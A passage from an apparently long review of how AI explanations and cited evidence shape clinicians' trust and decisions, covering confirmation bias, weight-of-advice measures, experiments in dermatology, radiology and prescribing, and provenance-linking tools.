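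Experts give more credit to advice that matches what they already think. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

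It can be rational for doctors to trust a tool more when it agrees with them. If a doctor is usually right, advice that contradicts the doctor is more likely to be wrong than advice that doesn't. It becomes a bias when the doctor gives agreement more weight than it deserves, which can only be shown with cases where the correct answer is known.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories use this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. The experts made each estimate first without AI, then again at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was real, and its cell detections were highly accurate on only about half of the images.

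The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. When the two were within 15 percentage points of each other and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When they were further apart, the AI's had 0.43 and the expert's had 0.47. The experts were also more confident when they shared the AI's error, at 3.87 on a five-point scale, than when the estimates were further apart, at 3.24.

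The way the researchers selected cases probably exaggerates the difference in weights. Both groups included only cases in which the final estimate was still wrong by more than five points. Suppose the true figure was 40%, the expert first estimated 70%, the AI estimated 42%, and the expert changed to 43%. The expert was right to follow the conflicting advice, but the case would be excluded because the final estimate was within five points of the true figure. The weight of 0.43 for conflicting advice is therefore probably too low.

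Rosbach and colleagues also found that the further the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate, the further the expert's final estimate was from the AI's, with a slope of 0.61. They acknowledge that this result alone can't establish bias. An expert who gave all advice the same weight, always settling halfway between the two estimates, would produce a slope of 0.5.

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second timer. They moved further towards the AI's estimates when rushed, averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption), against 0.49 without the timer. But how closely they followed the advice depended less on how close it was to their own estimates. Rushed experts seem to have followed the advice more whether or not it matched their own view. A doctor with a ten-minute appointment may have no time to form a view for the evidence to agree with.

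In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) uses the term "false confirmation error" for cases where a clinician is wrong and the AI confirms the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Rosenbacke, such errors made up two-thirds of physicians' errors when they used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed.

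Those physicians would presumably have been wrong without the AI too, so the figure doesn't show that it caused two-thirds of the errors. But a false confirmation can do harm later, because a doctor who feels confirmed may be less likely than an unsure one to order another test or ask a colleague. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a guide for health workers, warns about clinicians who accept AI-derived information uncritically because it agrees with their intuition, even when there is reason not to rely on the AI in that case.

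Explanations can have a similar effect. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and others in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The participants used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

### Checking only the surprises

Clinicians also say that they would look at the evidence mainly when a prediction surprises them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. One participant said they would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient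 as high-risk and they would have said moderate or low. If the ratings matched, the participant said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation."

The prototype was a mock-up with fixed risk levels, so the study recorded what clinicians expected to do rather than what they did. Participants also wanted explanations for different reasons. Some wanted to know how much of the risk came from homelessness or drug use so they could do something about it. An explanation would be useful to them even when the risk was exactly what they expected.

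Checking only predictions whose evidence doesn't align with the clinician's own interpretation can be efficient if few wrong predictions have aligned evidence. Of 100 predictions from the tool in the table, 20 are wrong. If 20% of the wrong predictions have aligned evidence, the clinician will check 40 predictions and find 16 of the 20 errors, assuming every check succeeds. If 60% do, the clinician will check 32 predictions and find only 8 errors. The other 12 will be among the 68 unchecked predictions.

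The clinician can't learn from experience which of these tools they have, because they never check the predictions they agree with, which is where the missed errors are. Checking a random sample of these cases would help, but it would mean spending time on the patients who seem to need it least.

Familiarity may reduce checking further. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Twelve said that clinicians trust a tool when it fits the way they already think. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once staff have learned that its alerts are accurate. They interviewed each person only once, so they did not observe this change.

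The participants also saw two different explanations for the same alert. They mostly didn't mind the differences as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study can't show whether this tolerance would have led them to accept a wrong one.

In intensive care, staff can reasonably rely on a tool's track record because they find out within hours whether a patient has deteriorated. Cerebra predicts years ahead, so a doctor could use it for hundreds of patients before learning how many of its predictions came true. Until then, the doctor's main feedback would be how often they agreed with the tool, and their trust in it could grow steadily without any evidence that it was accurate.

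Kelly and colleagues saw something similar within a single session. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at a Danish online clinic while each used the treatment tool on invented cases. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Another was undecided about the first case and adopted the tool's prediction. The researchers warn that early agreement may lead clinicians to rely on the tool sooner and also encourage confirmation bias.

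In those sessions, the tool was most useful in a case where it cited evidence the psychologists had overlooked. The patient's questionnaire scores were all low, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The tool suggested treatment for a specific phobia and cited the patient's own answer to a question about having one. The psychologists could confirm that answer in the record at once, which gave them a better reason to accept the suggestion than agreement with their existing views would have.

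In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians' reactions in real cases. They spent 18 months following the developers of a Norwegian tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The hospital allowed the team to show clinicians the tool's result only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's care, so their judgement was independent of it.

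The tool gave the first of nine infants a 1% risk of cerebral palsy, which matched the clinicians' view. They shrugged and remarked that it was good to agree with the machine. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so the clinicians learned little from agreeing with the tool that the risk was low. The tool also gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this infant, and one asked to see what the prediction was based on.

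The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model. Instead, they added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video, and the clinicians used it to decide which parts to watch again. One developer concluded that explainable AI had not convinced the clinicians and that "it is just the output". That understates what the graph added. The clinicians had been dissatisfied with the single risk score, and the graph, though also made of outputs, showed them where to find evidence they could judge for themselves.

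The eighth infant was the only case of serious disagreement. The tool gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One of them asked, "what did I miss?", watched the video again and carried out a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch. Sporsem and colleagues don't report whether the child was later diagnosed, so we can't tell whether the tool or the clinicians were closer to the truth. But the disagreement led the clinicians to reassess the infant, which they probably wouldn't have done if the tool had agreed with them.

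### Plausibility as a test of an explanation

Researchers who develop explanation methods often test them by asking whether people find the results convincing, or whether the highlighted features match those an expert would choose. Jin, Li and Hamarneh object to using this criterion, called plausibility, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where "XAI" means explainable AI. They cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

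Their objection applies even when an explanation accurately describes how a model reached its prediction. How convincing the explanation seems, they argue, depends on the person reading it and adds no information about the model. We judge other people's explanations by whether they make sense to us, but humans and machines make decisions differently, so an explanation that seems strange may still accurately describe how the model works. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that the human knowledge used to judge explanations is independent of the model, which may work in a way that nobody would find plausible.

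Jin and colleagues are most concerned about plausible explanations for wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. These lead people to trust a particular prediction they should reject. If developers choose whichever method produces the most plausible explanations, they will make wrong predictions more convincing as well as right ones. In the Bayes example, this could move a tool from the 20% row to the 60% row, and clinicians would prefer the new explanations but learn less from them.

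Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that it was right. Jin and colleagues mention an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

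*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, still treats plausibility as desirable because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. Busy doctors benefit from explanations that are easier to interpret, but making them easier to accept helps only if the prediction deserves to be accepted.

A better defence is that clinicians have little else to go on. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. The woman's doctor can't rerun the model but knows a good deal about dementia and about her, and it would be odd to tell the doctor to ignore that knowledge when looking at the list. Chanda and colleagues defend their own tool similarly. They accept that training it to give human-like reasons may stop it from finding patterns humans miss,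 but they think this is worth it in melanoma diagnosis because clinicians can verify familiar reasons.

This defence works better for rejecting predictions than for accepting them. Skin images sometimes contain rulers or surgical ink, and a model can learn to associate these with melanoma. A dermatologist who saw that a diagnosis depended on a ruler would be right to distrust it. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and cites clearly irrelevant evidence like this for 1% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. A prediction with such evidence has only a 17% chance of being right. A prediction without it has an 83% chance, only slightly above the original 80%.

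Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate step that can help people verify decisions, provided developers first make sure that plausible explanations accompany good predictions. Developers can use Bayes' rule to test this premise. They would ask clinicians to record their own readings of past patients, then compare those readings with the tool's evidence and report how often the two align, separately for right and wrong predictions.

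Without those figures, the woman's doctor can still use "memory complaint" as a reason to test her memory. The result would not depend on the sentence about her husband or on what the doctor already suspected.

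## How cited evidence changes decisions when the tool is right and when it is wrong

Researchers can measure reliance as a weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor first estimates 20%, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the doctor has given the tool's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts the tool's estimate. The 76-year-old woman's doctor, who moved from 30% to 55% after seeing the tool's 62%, gave the advice a weight of 0.78.

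The measure can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, so it leaves out cases where the tool only confirms what the doctor thought. If the tool advises 62%, a move from 58% to 62% also gets the same score as a move from 20% to 62%. The measure doesn't suit a choice between diagnoses either, so many experiments compare people's accuracy when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

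### When more weight is an improvement

Suppose a doctor and a tool are 40 points apart on a series of patients, and one of them always has the right figure. Let $p$ be the share of these patients for whom the tool is right, $w_r$ the weight the doctor gives to right advice, and $w_w$ the weight the doctor gives to wrong advice. The doctor's average error, in percentage points, is

$$40\,\bigl[\,p\,(1-w_r)+(1-p)\,w_w\,\bigr]$$

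| Effect of the cited evidence | Weight of right advice | Weight of wrong advice | Average error if the tool is right for 80% | Average error if it is right for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Adds weight to all advice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 20.0 |
| Adds weight to right advice only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 16.0 |

If cited evidence makes a doctor rely more on all of the tool's advice, right or wrong, it lowers the average error only if the tool is right more often than the doctor when they disagree. Telling the doctor to follow the tool more closely would have the same effect. For patients with wrong predictions, the added reliance raises the average error from 20 points to 28. Evidence helps a doctor judge individual predictions only if it increases the doctor's reliance on right advice more than on wrong advice.

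### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In one of its experiments, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the tool was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, all of which gave the tool's prediction and its confidence. Three displays each added a different explanation: a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few sentences written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

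| Display | Change in accuracy when the tool was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the tool was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the tool was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the tool was wrong. At those rates, written explanations would improve average accuracy for any tool that is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who reported only the average would therefore describe them as a success, even though they don't help people recognise the tool's errors.

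The written explanations rarely invented features of the mole. More often, they applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. For one harmless but irregular mole that the tool had classified as melanoma, the explanation cited a mismatch between its two halves. Lay participants were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. When the tool was right, written explanations helped them more than heatmaps or similar images did, most noticeably among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

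The study's 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, which was to type their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without the tool, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The tool's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. When the tool was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their training and resisted the tool's errors.

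The accuracy figures don't fully support that conclusion. People who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician switches from their own wrong diagnosis to the tool's wrong diagnosis, accuracy stays the same, but the patient might be worse off if the tool's mistake is more dangerous.

Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only about images that the tool also got right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. This suggests that expertise offers some protection, but the label also covers people who ignored the tool and misjudged the images it got wrong on their own. Someone who ignored the tool and had an accuracy of 11.5% would misjudge two such images 78% of the time.

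Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with a written explanation. But according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), this difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that explanations made physicians worse.

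Written explanations helped physicians judge how far to trust their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without the tool. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful could refer those patients to a dermatologist.

### Seeing the tool's output first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of presentation. Half of the groups answered alone and then saw the tool's output. The other half saw the output from the start, answered, and then reconsidered after it had disappeared. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

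The researchers nevertheless warn against showing the output first, because it seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. In Columbia DBMI's article, the lead author, Orson Xu, calls this "particularly strong deference". But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people.

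An experiment with sleep specialists gives some support for using a tool after forming a judgement. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. They used an AI tool either from the start or to check their finished work, and the tool explained its output in only some conditions. When the professionals used the tool as a later check, explanations improved their median performance in finding individual arousals by about 30%. Most still preferred help from the start, which was faster.

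The size of that improvement is uncertain because there were only eight participants. The comparison also used the same clinical standard used to train the tool, so participants who moved towards the tool's answers would tend to score better. Measuring how much their own judgement had improved would require a standard set independently of the tool.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn to discount a bad tool once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total, recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned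 whether the patient had recovered.

The labels in the first experiment were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51.0 for the others.

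In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others, which shows that they had accepted a false classification and also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. A dementia tool could create a similar problem. If doctors give memory tests only to patients the tool rates as high-risk, they will find most of their dementia cases among those patients even if the ratings are no better than chance.

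Some physicians may also have misunderstood the rating scale and reported the recovery rate instead of the drug's effect. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This misunderstanding would explain why the ratings were too high, but not why they differed between the two groups.

The disease was invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of it and little reason to doubt the labels at the start. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, but they think the recoveries should have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. A doctor assessing someone for dementia knows far more about the disease, but won't learn for years whether the prediction was right.

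Physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability, at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who trusted it more did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did. The labels came without reasons, so neither experiment shows whether cited evidence would have made the physicians more or less sceptical.

### Explanations that clinicians accept more readily

Clinicians accept advice more readily when it comes with a clinical explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested three displays with 63 surgeons and physicians: the tool's result alone, the result with a plot of Shapley values, and the result with both the plot and a clinical explanation in words. Participants made decisions about six written cases before and after seeing the output, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice.

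Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. Scores on a standard usability questionnaire (0 to 100) rose from 60.3 with the result alone to 68.5 with the plot and 72.7 with the clinical explanation. Participants were also less likely to say the system was inconsistent. Clinicians evidently preferred this display, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if acceptance rises more for right advice than for wrong advice.

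The display with the clinical explanation changed the content and the format, so either could have made the difference. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the two in experiments with the general public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted one attribution method more than Shapley values, but much of this preference seemed to come from that method being presented as text. A tool could therefore gain acceptance by presenting its evidence as text, even if the evidence is no better.

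### Accurate patient values and wrong recommendations

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment whose explanations were most like a list of cited factors. The explanations referred to details of written cases. The study recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a hospital in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. Students earned more money if they put more points on the right drug.

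The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to see explanations. One case was a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and abnormal blood fats. The explanation cited his age and medical history, compared his cholesterol and triglyceride values with recommended levels, and gave reasons for choosing one drug over another. A student could have checked every value against the case in seconds, but matching values would not have shown whether the recommendation was right.

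When GPT-4o was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7% on the right drug, compared with 87.4% for students who didn't. When it was wrong, students who saw explanations put 9.4% on the right drug, compared with 14.3% for those who didn't. The effect was much larger when either the student's first choice or the recommendation was right, but not both.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's recommendation | Points on the right drug, without an explanation | With an explanation |
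|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students who had started with the wrong drug by about 14 points when GPT-4o's recommendation was right, but harmed students who had started with the right drug by about as much when it was wrong. Students with explanations did better on average because GPT-4o was right more often than wrong, not because the explanations helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

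Khanna and colleagues used a measure similar to weight of advice to test whether the students relied too much on GPT-4o. A large shift can be justified. Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being the right choice, and a tool with 73.4% accuracy then recommends it. If the tool's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, the student should raise that estimate to about 83% under Bayes' rule. The researchers did this calculation in reverse, using each student's shift to work out how accurate the tool would have to be to justify it.

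Without explanations, the students responded to right recommendations as if the tool were 83.9% accurate, and to wrong ones as if it were 75.8% accurate. With explanations, these figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. The students gave more weight to right advice in both conditions, so they had some ability to recognise errors. But explanations raised the two figures by similar amounts, about four and three points. When the response was measured as the total change in a student's percentages, explanations increased it more for wrong advice than for right advice.

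Explanations seemed to do the most harm to students who were competent but unsure of themselves. They raised these students' accuracy by 3.6 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancel out with a tool that is right 73% of the time. This exploratory analysis needs confirmation, but it suggests that explanations can mislead people who are sensibly cautious about their own knowledge.

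Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty helped. Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the recommendation was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities (standard error 2.4) and by 3.1 points without them (standard error 2.1). That difference could easily be due to chance, although the researchers conclude that probabilities made the explanations more harmful.

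Seeing probabilities also helped students when the recommendation was wrong. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities put 11.6% on the right drug, against 7.3% for those who saw only one drug. They did slightly worse when the recommendation was right, at 91.7% against 95.6%. Showing the uncertainty seems to have made the students rely less on GPT-4o, whether it was right or wrong.

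All the students recorded their own answer before seeing the recommendation, which is the order Xu and colleagues favour. This didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but the experiment had no group that saw the recommendation first for comparison.

### Correct explanations for wrong predictions

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty tool. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Adding heatmaps that could have revealed the bias did not significantly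 improve accuracy.

This result alone doesn't show whether the explanations were too hard to interpret or the clinicians paid them too little attention. *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) assessed the quality of the explanation separately from the correctness of the advice. Eighty-five doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays, but were not specialist radiologists, each judged 80 images. They saw 20 with each of four displays: the tool's advice alone, or the advice with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right for 70% of the images. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

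When the advice was wrong, participants who saw a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Written explanations misled participants most when the information in them was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the tool wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly.

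When the tool was right but its explanation was poor, participants shown heatmaps or both kinds of explanation could mistake the poor explanation for a sign of bad advice. Participants shown only written explanations did better here because they tended to agree with even poor explanations. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

These results show that checking the record is not enough. A doctor who confirms every cited factor knows the explanation is correct, but in this experiment correct explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. An explanation's correctness was still a clue to whether the advice was right, because wrong advice generally came with worse explanations. Participants used this clue better when they saw a heatmap, with or without text, than when they saw only text.

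Participants ranked written explanations highest on average and heatmaps lowest, below even the advice alone. They estimated that the tool was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, although its accuracy was identical. The displays they preferred were not the ones that helped them most, so a hospital that chose a display based on its doctors' preferences could end up with the one that made them most likely to follow wrong advice.

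### Where doctors look

Eye-tracking can show whether clinicians look at an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. The physicians made prescribing decisions before and after seeing AI recommendations, some safe and some unsafe, with several kinds of explanation on the screen.

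The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably more at the explanations of unsafe recommendations, and those who rated explanations as more useful did not spend more time looking at them. With only 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Physicians may also not have needed to study the explanation if they could recognise an unsafe dose from their own knowledge of the patient.

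*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that dermatologists had more fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) when they disagreed with the tool and when lesions were complex. Difficult images probably cause both disagreement and longer inspection, so the extra fixations don't prove that the dermatologists were checking the tool's reasons.

In that study, explanations raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with using a standard AI tool without them. In the earlier melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations had raised accuracy by less than one point, and trust had barely depended on whether clinicians shared the tool's reasons. Explanations may be more useful to specialists doing a task they know well, when the reasons refer to features they can see. But a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show whether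 the dermatologists rejected more of the tool's errors or just accepted more of its correct diagnoses.

### From images and short cases to patient records

Most of these experiments used images, and even those with written cases gave participants only a small amount of information about each patient.

| Study | Evidence shown with the advice | What participants could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
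| Xu and colleagues | A heatmap, similar images or text | One photograph |
| Kayser and colleagues | A heatmap, text or both | One X-ray and brief patient details |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A heatmap | A written case and an X-ray |
| Kraft and colleagues | Highlighted parts of a sleep recording | The recording |
| Khanna and colleagues | Text that cites patient details | A short written case |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | A Shapley plot, with or without text | A written case |
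| Vinas and colleagues | None | The recoveries of 60 patients |

The persuasive effect of written explanations seems the most likely to carry over to patient records. It appeared with photographs, X-rays and written cases, and in lay people, medical students and a mixed group of students and doctors. Cerebra's language models also write fluent explanations. The heatmap results are less relevant to Cerebra's coded records and notes, where a doctor reads a label or a quotation instead of interpreting a coloured region.

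It is less certain how strongly the effect would influence experienced doctors. Khanna and colleagues studied only students, and the physicians' accuracy in the skin-disease experiment was already too low to fall much. Exam-style cases also have one right answer, while a dementia tool gives a probability.

Checking cited evidence can take much longer in a patient record than on an X-ray. In the X-ray experiment, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a heatmap, and everything they needed was already on the screen. Checking eight cited factors against a patient record could take about 19 minutes. Doctors may therefore check less in practice than the participants in these experiments did, and rely more on how convincing the list of factors sounds.

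But a doctor who does open the record may find a clearer answer than an image can give. Dermatologists can reasonably disagree about whether a mole is asymmetrical, but the full sentence in the woman's progress note leaves little doubt that her husband is the forgetful one. None of these experiments tested how often clinicians find that kind of error, because none gave them both a false cited factor and a long record to search. In a short written case, clinicians would have seen the whole sentence about her husband from the start.

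## Ways to make cited evidence easier to check

Clinicians could check a cited factor more easily if the dashboard let them quickly open the note at the sentence behind it. Developers have built tools that check a recommendation claim by claim, repeat a diagnosis with one finding left out, or show where the evidence allows more than one reading. Most studies of these tools measured what clinicians thought of them, and few measured whether clinicians made better decisions.

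### From a statement to its sentence

A provenance link leads from a displayed statement to the exact place in the record it came from. Many tools cite only a document, so the reader has to search a long note for the relevant line. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) describe software that finds the line automatically. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in an AI-written summary of the patient's history, the software opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

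To find the match, the software turns each sentence of the summary and the note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares two lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The resulting score is close to 1 for sentences with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The software links each summary sentence to the highest-scoring sentence in its source note. It classes the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70, a threshold the developers chose by reviewing matches themselves and did not validate statistically.

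"Verified" is a strong word for this, because two sentences can be similar without one supporting the other. "Hallucinations" and "no hallucinations" have the same subject and could well score above 0.70. The link is useful because the clinician can see the "no" in the source, which the score may not reflect.

In the 76-year-old woman's case, clicking "memory complaint" would highlight the full sentence, including the word "husband". A single link is less helpful when the evidence is spread out. If the note had said "Came with her husband. Increasingly forgetful since the autumn", the highlight would fall on the second sentence, but the clue about her husband would be in the first. If the tool cited the stroke she never had, the link would lead to one of the five notes that mention it and not to the neurologist's correction.

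Provenance links therefore help clinicians check record match, but only for the findings a tool displays. They don't establish faithfulness, because the software picks the most similar sentence whether or not that sentence influenced the output.

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface with 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians, in video sessions of about 30 minutes using invented patient charts. The interface scored an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and six answered 6 or lower. Participants liked being able to check the statements that seemed important or unexpected without losing their place in the summary.

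The study did not measure how long the checks took, how accurate they were, or whether anyone noticed an unsupported statement. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the links help clinicians find errors. All three disclose that they own shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface. This is a reason to want an independent comparison with ordinary document citations, though it doesn't make the usability score wrong.

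A stricter approach is to make a language model quote its evidence word for word, so that a program can check that the quotation appears in the source. *Show Your Work* examines this requirement for models that classify the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. A text search would catch an invented quotation, but it would accept the five words about the husband.

### Checking a recommendation claim by claim

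Another method, atomic fact-checking, splits an AI's answer into individual claims and checks each one against a source. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) applied it to medical questions in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. An overlapping team, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), then ran a randomised trial of the method with cancer treatment recommendations, reported in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*.

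In this trial, the claims linked to treatment guidelines, not to the patient's record. Such a link can show that a guideline recommends a drug for patients with a certain mutation, but not that this patient has the mutation. It helps a clinician judge relevance, but the clinician still has to check separately whether the claim matches the record.

In the trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with atomic fact-checking. Average trust rose by almost one standard deviation (an effect size of 0.94), compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the AI transparent. These increases are large, but the abstract gives results only for trust, not for correct decisions.

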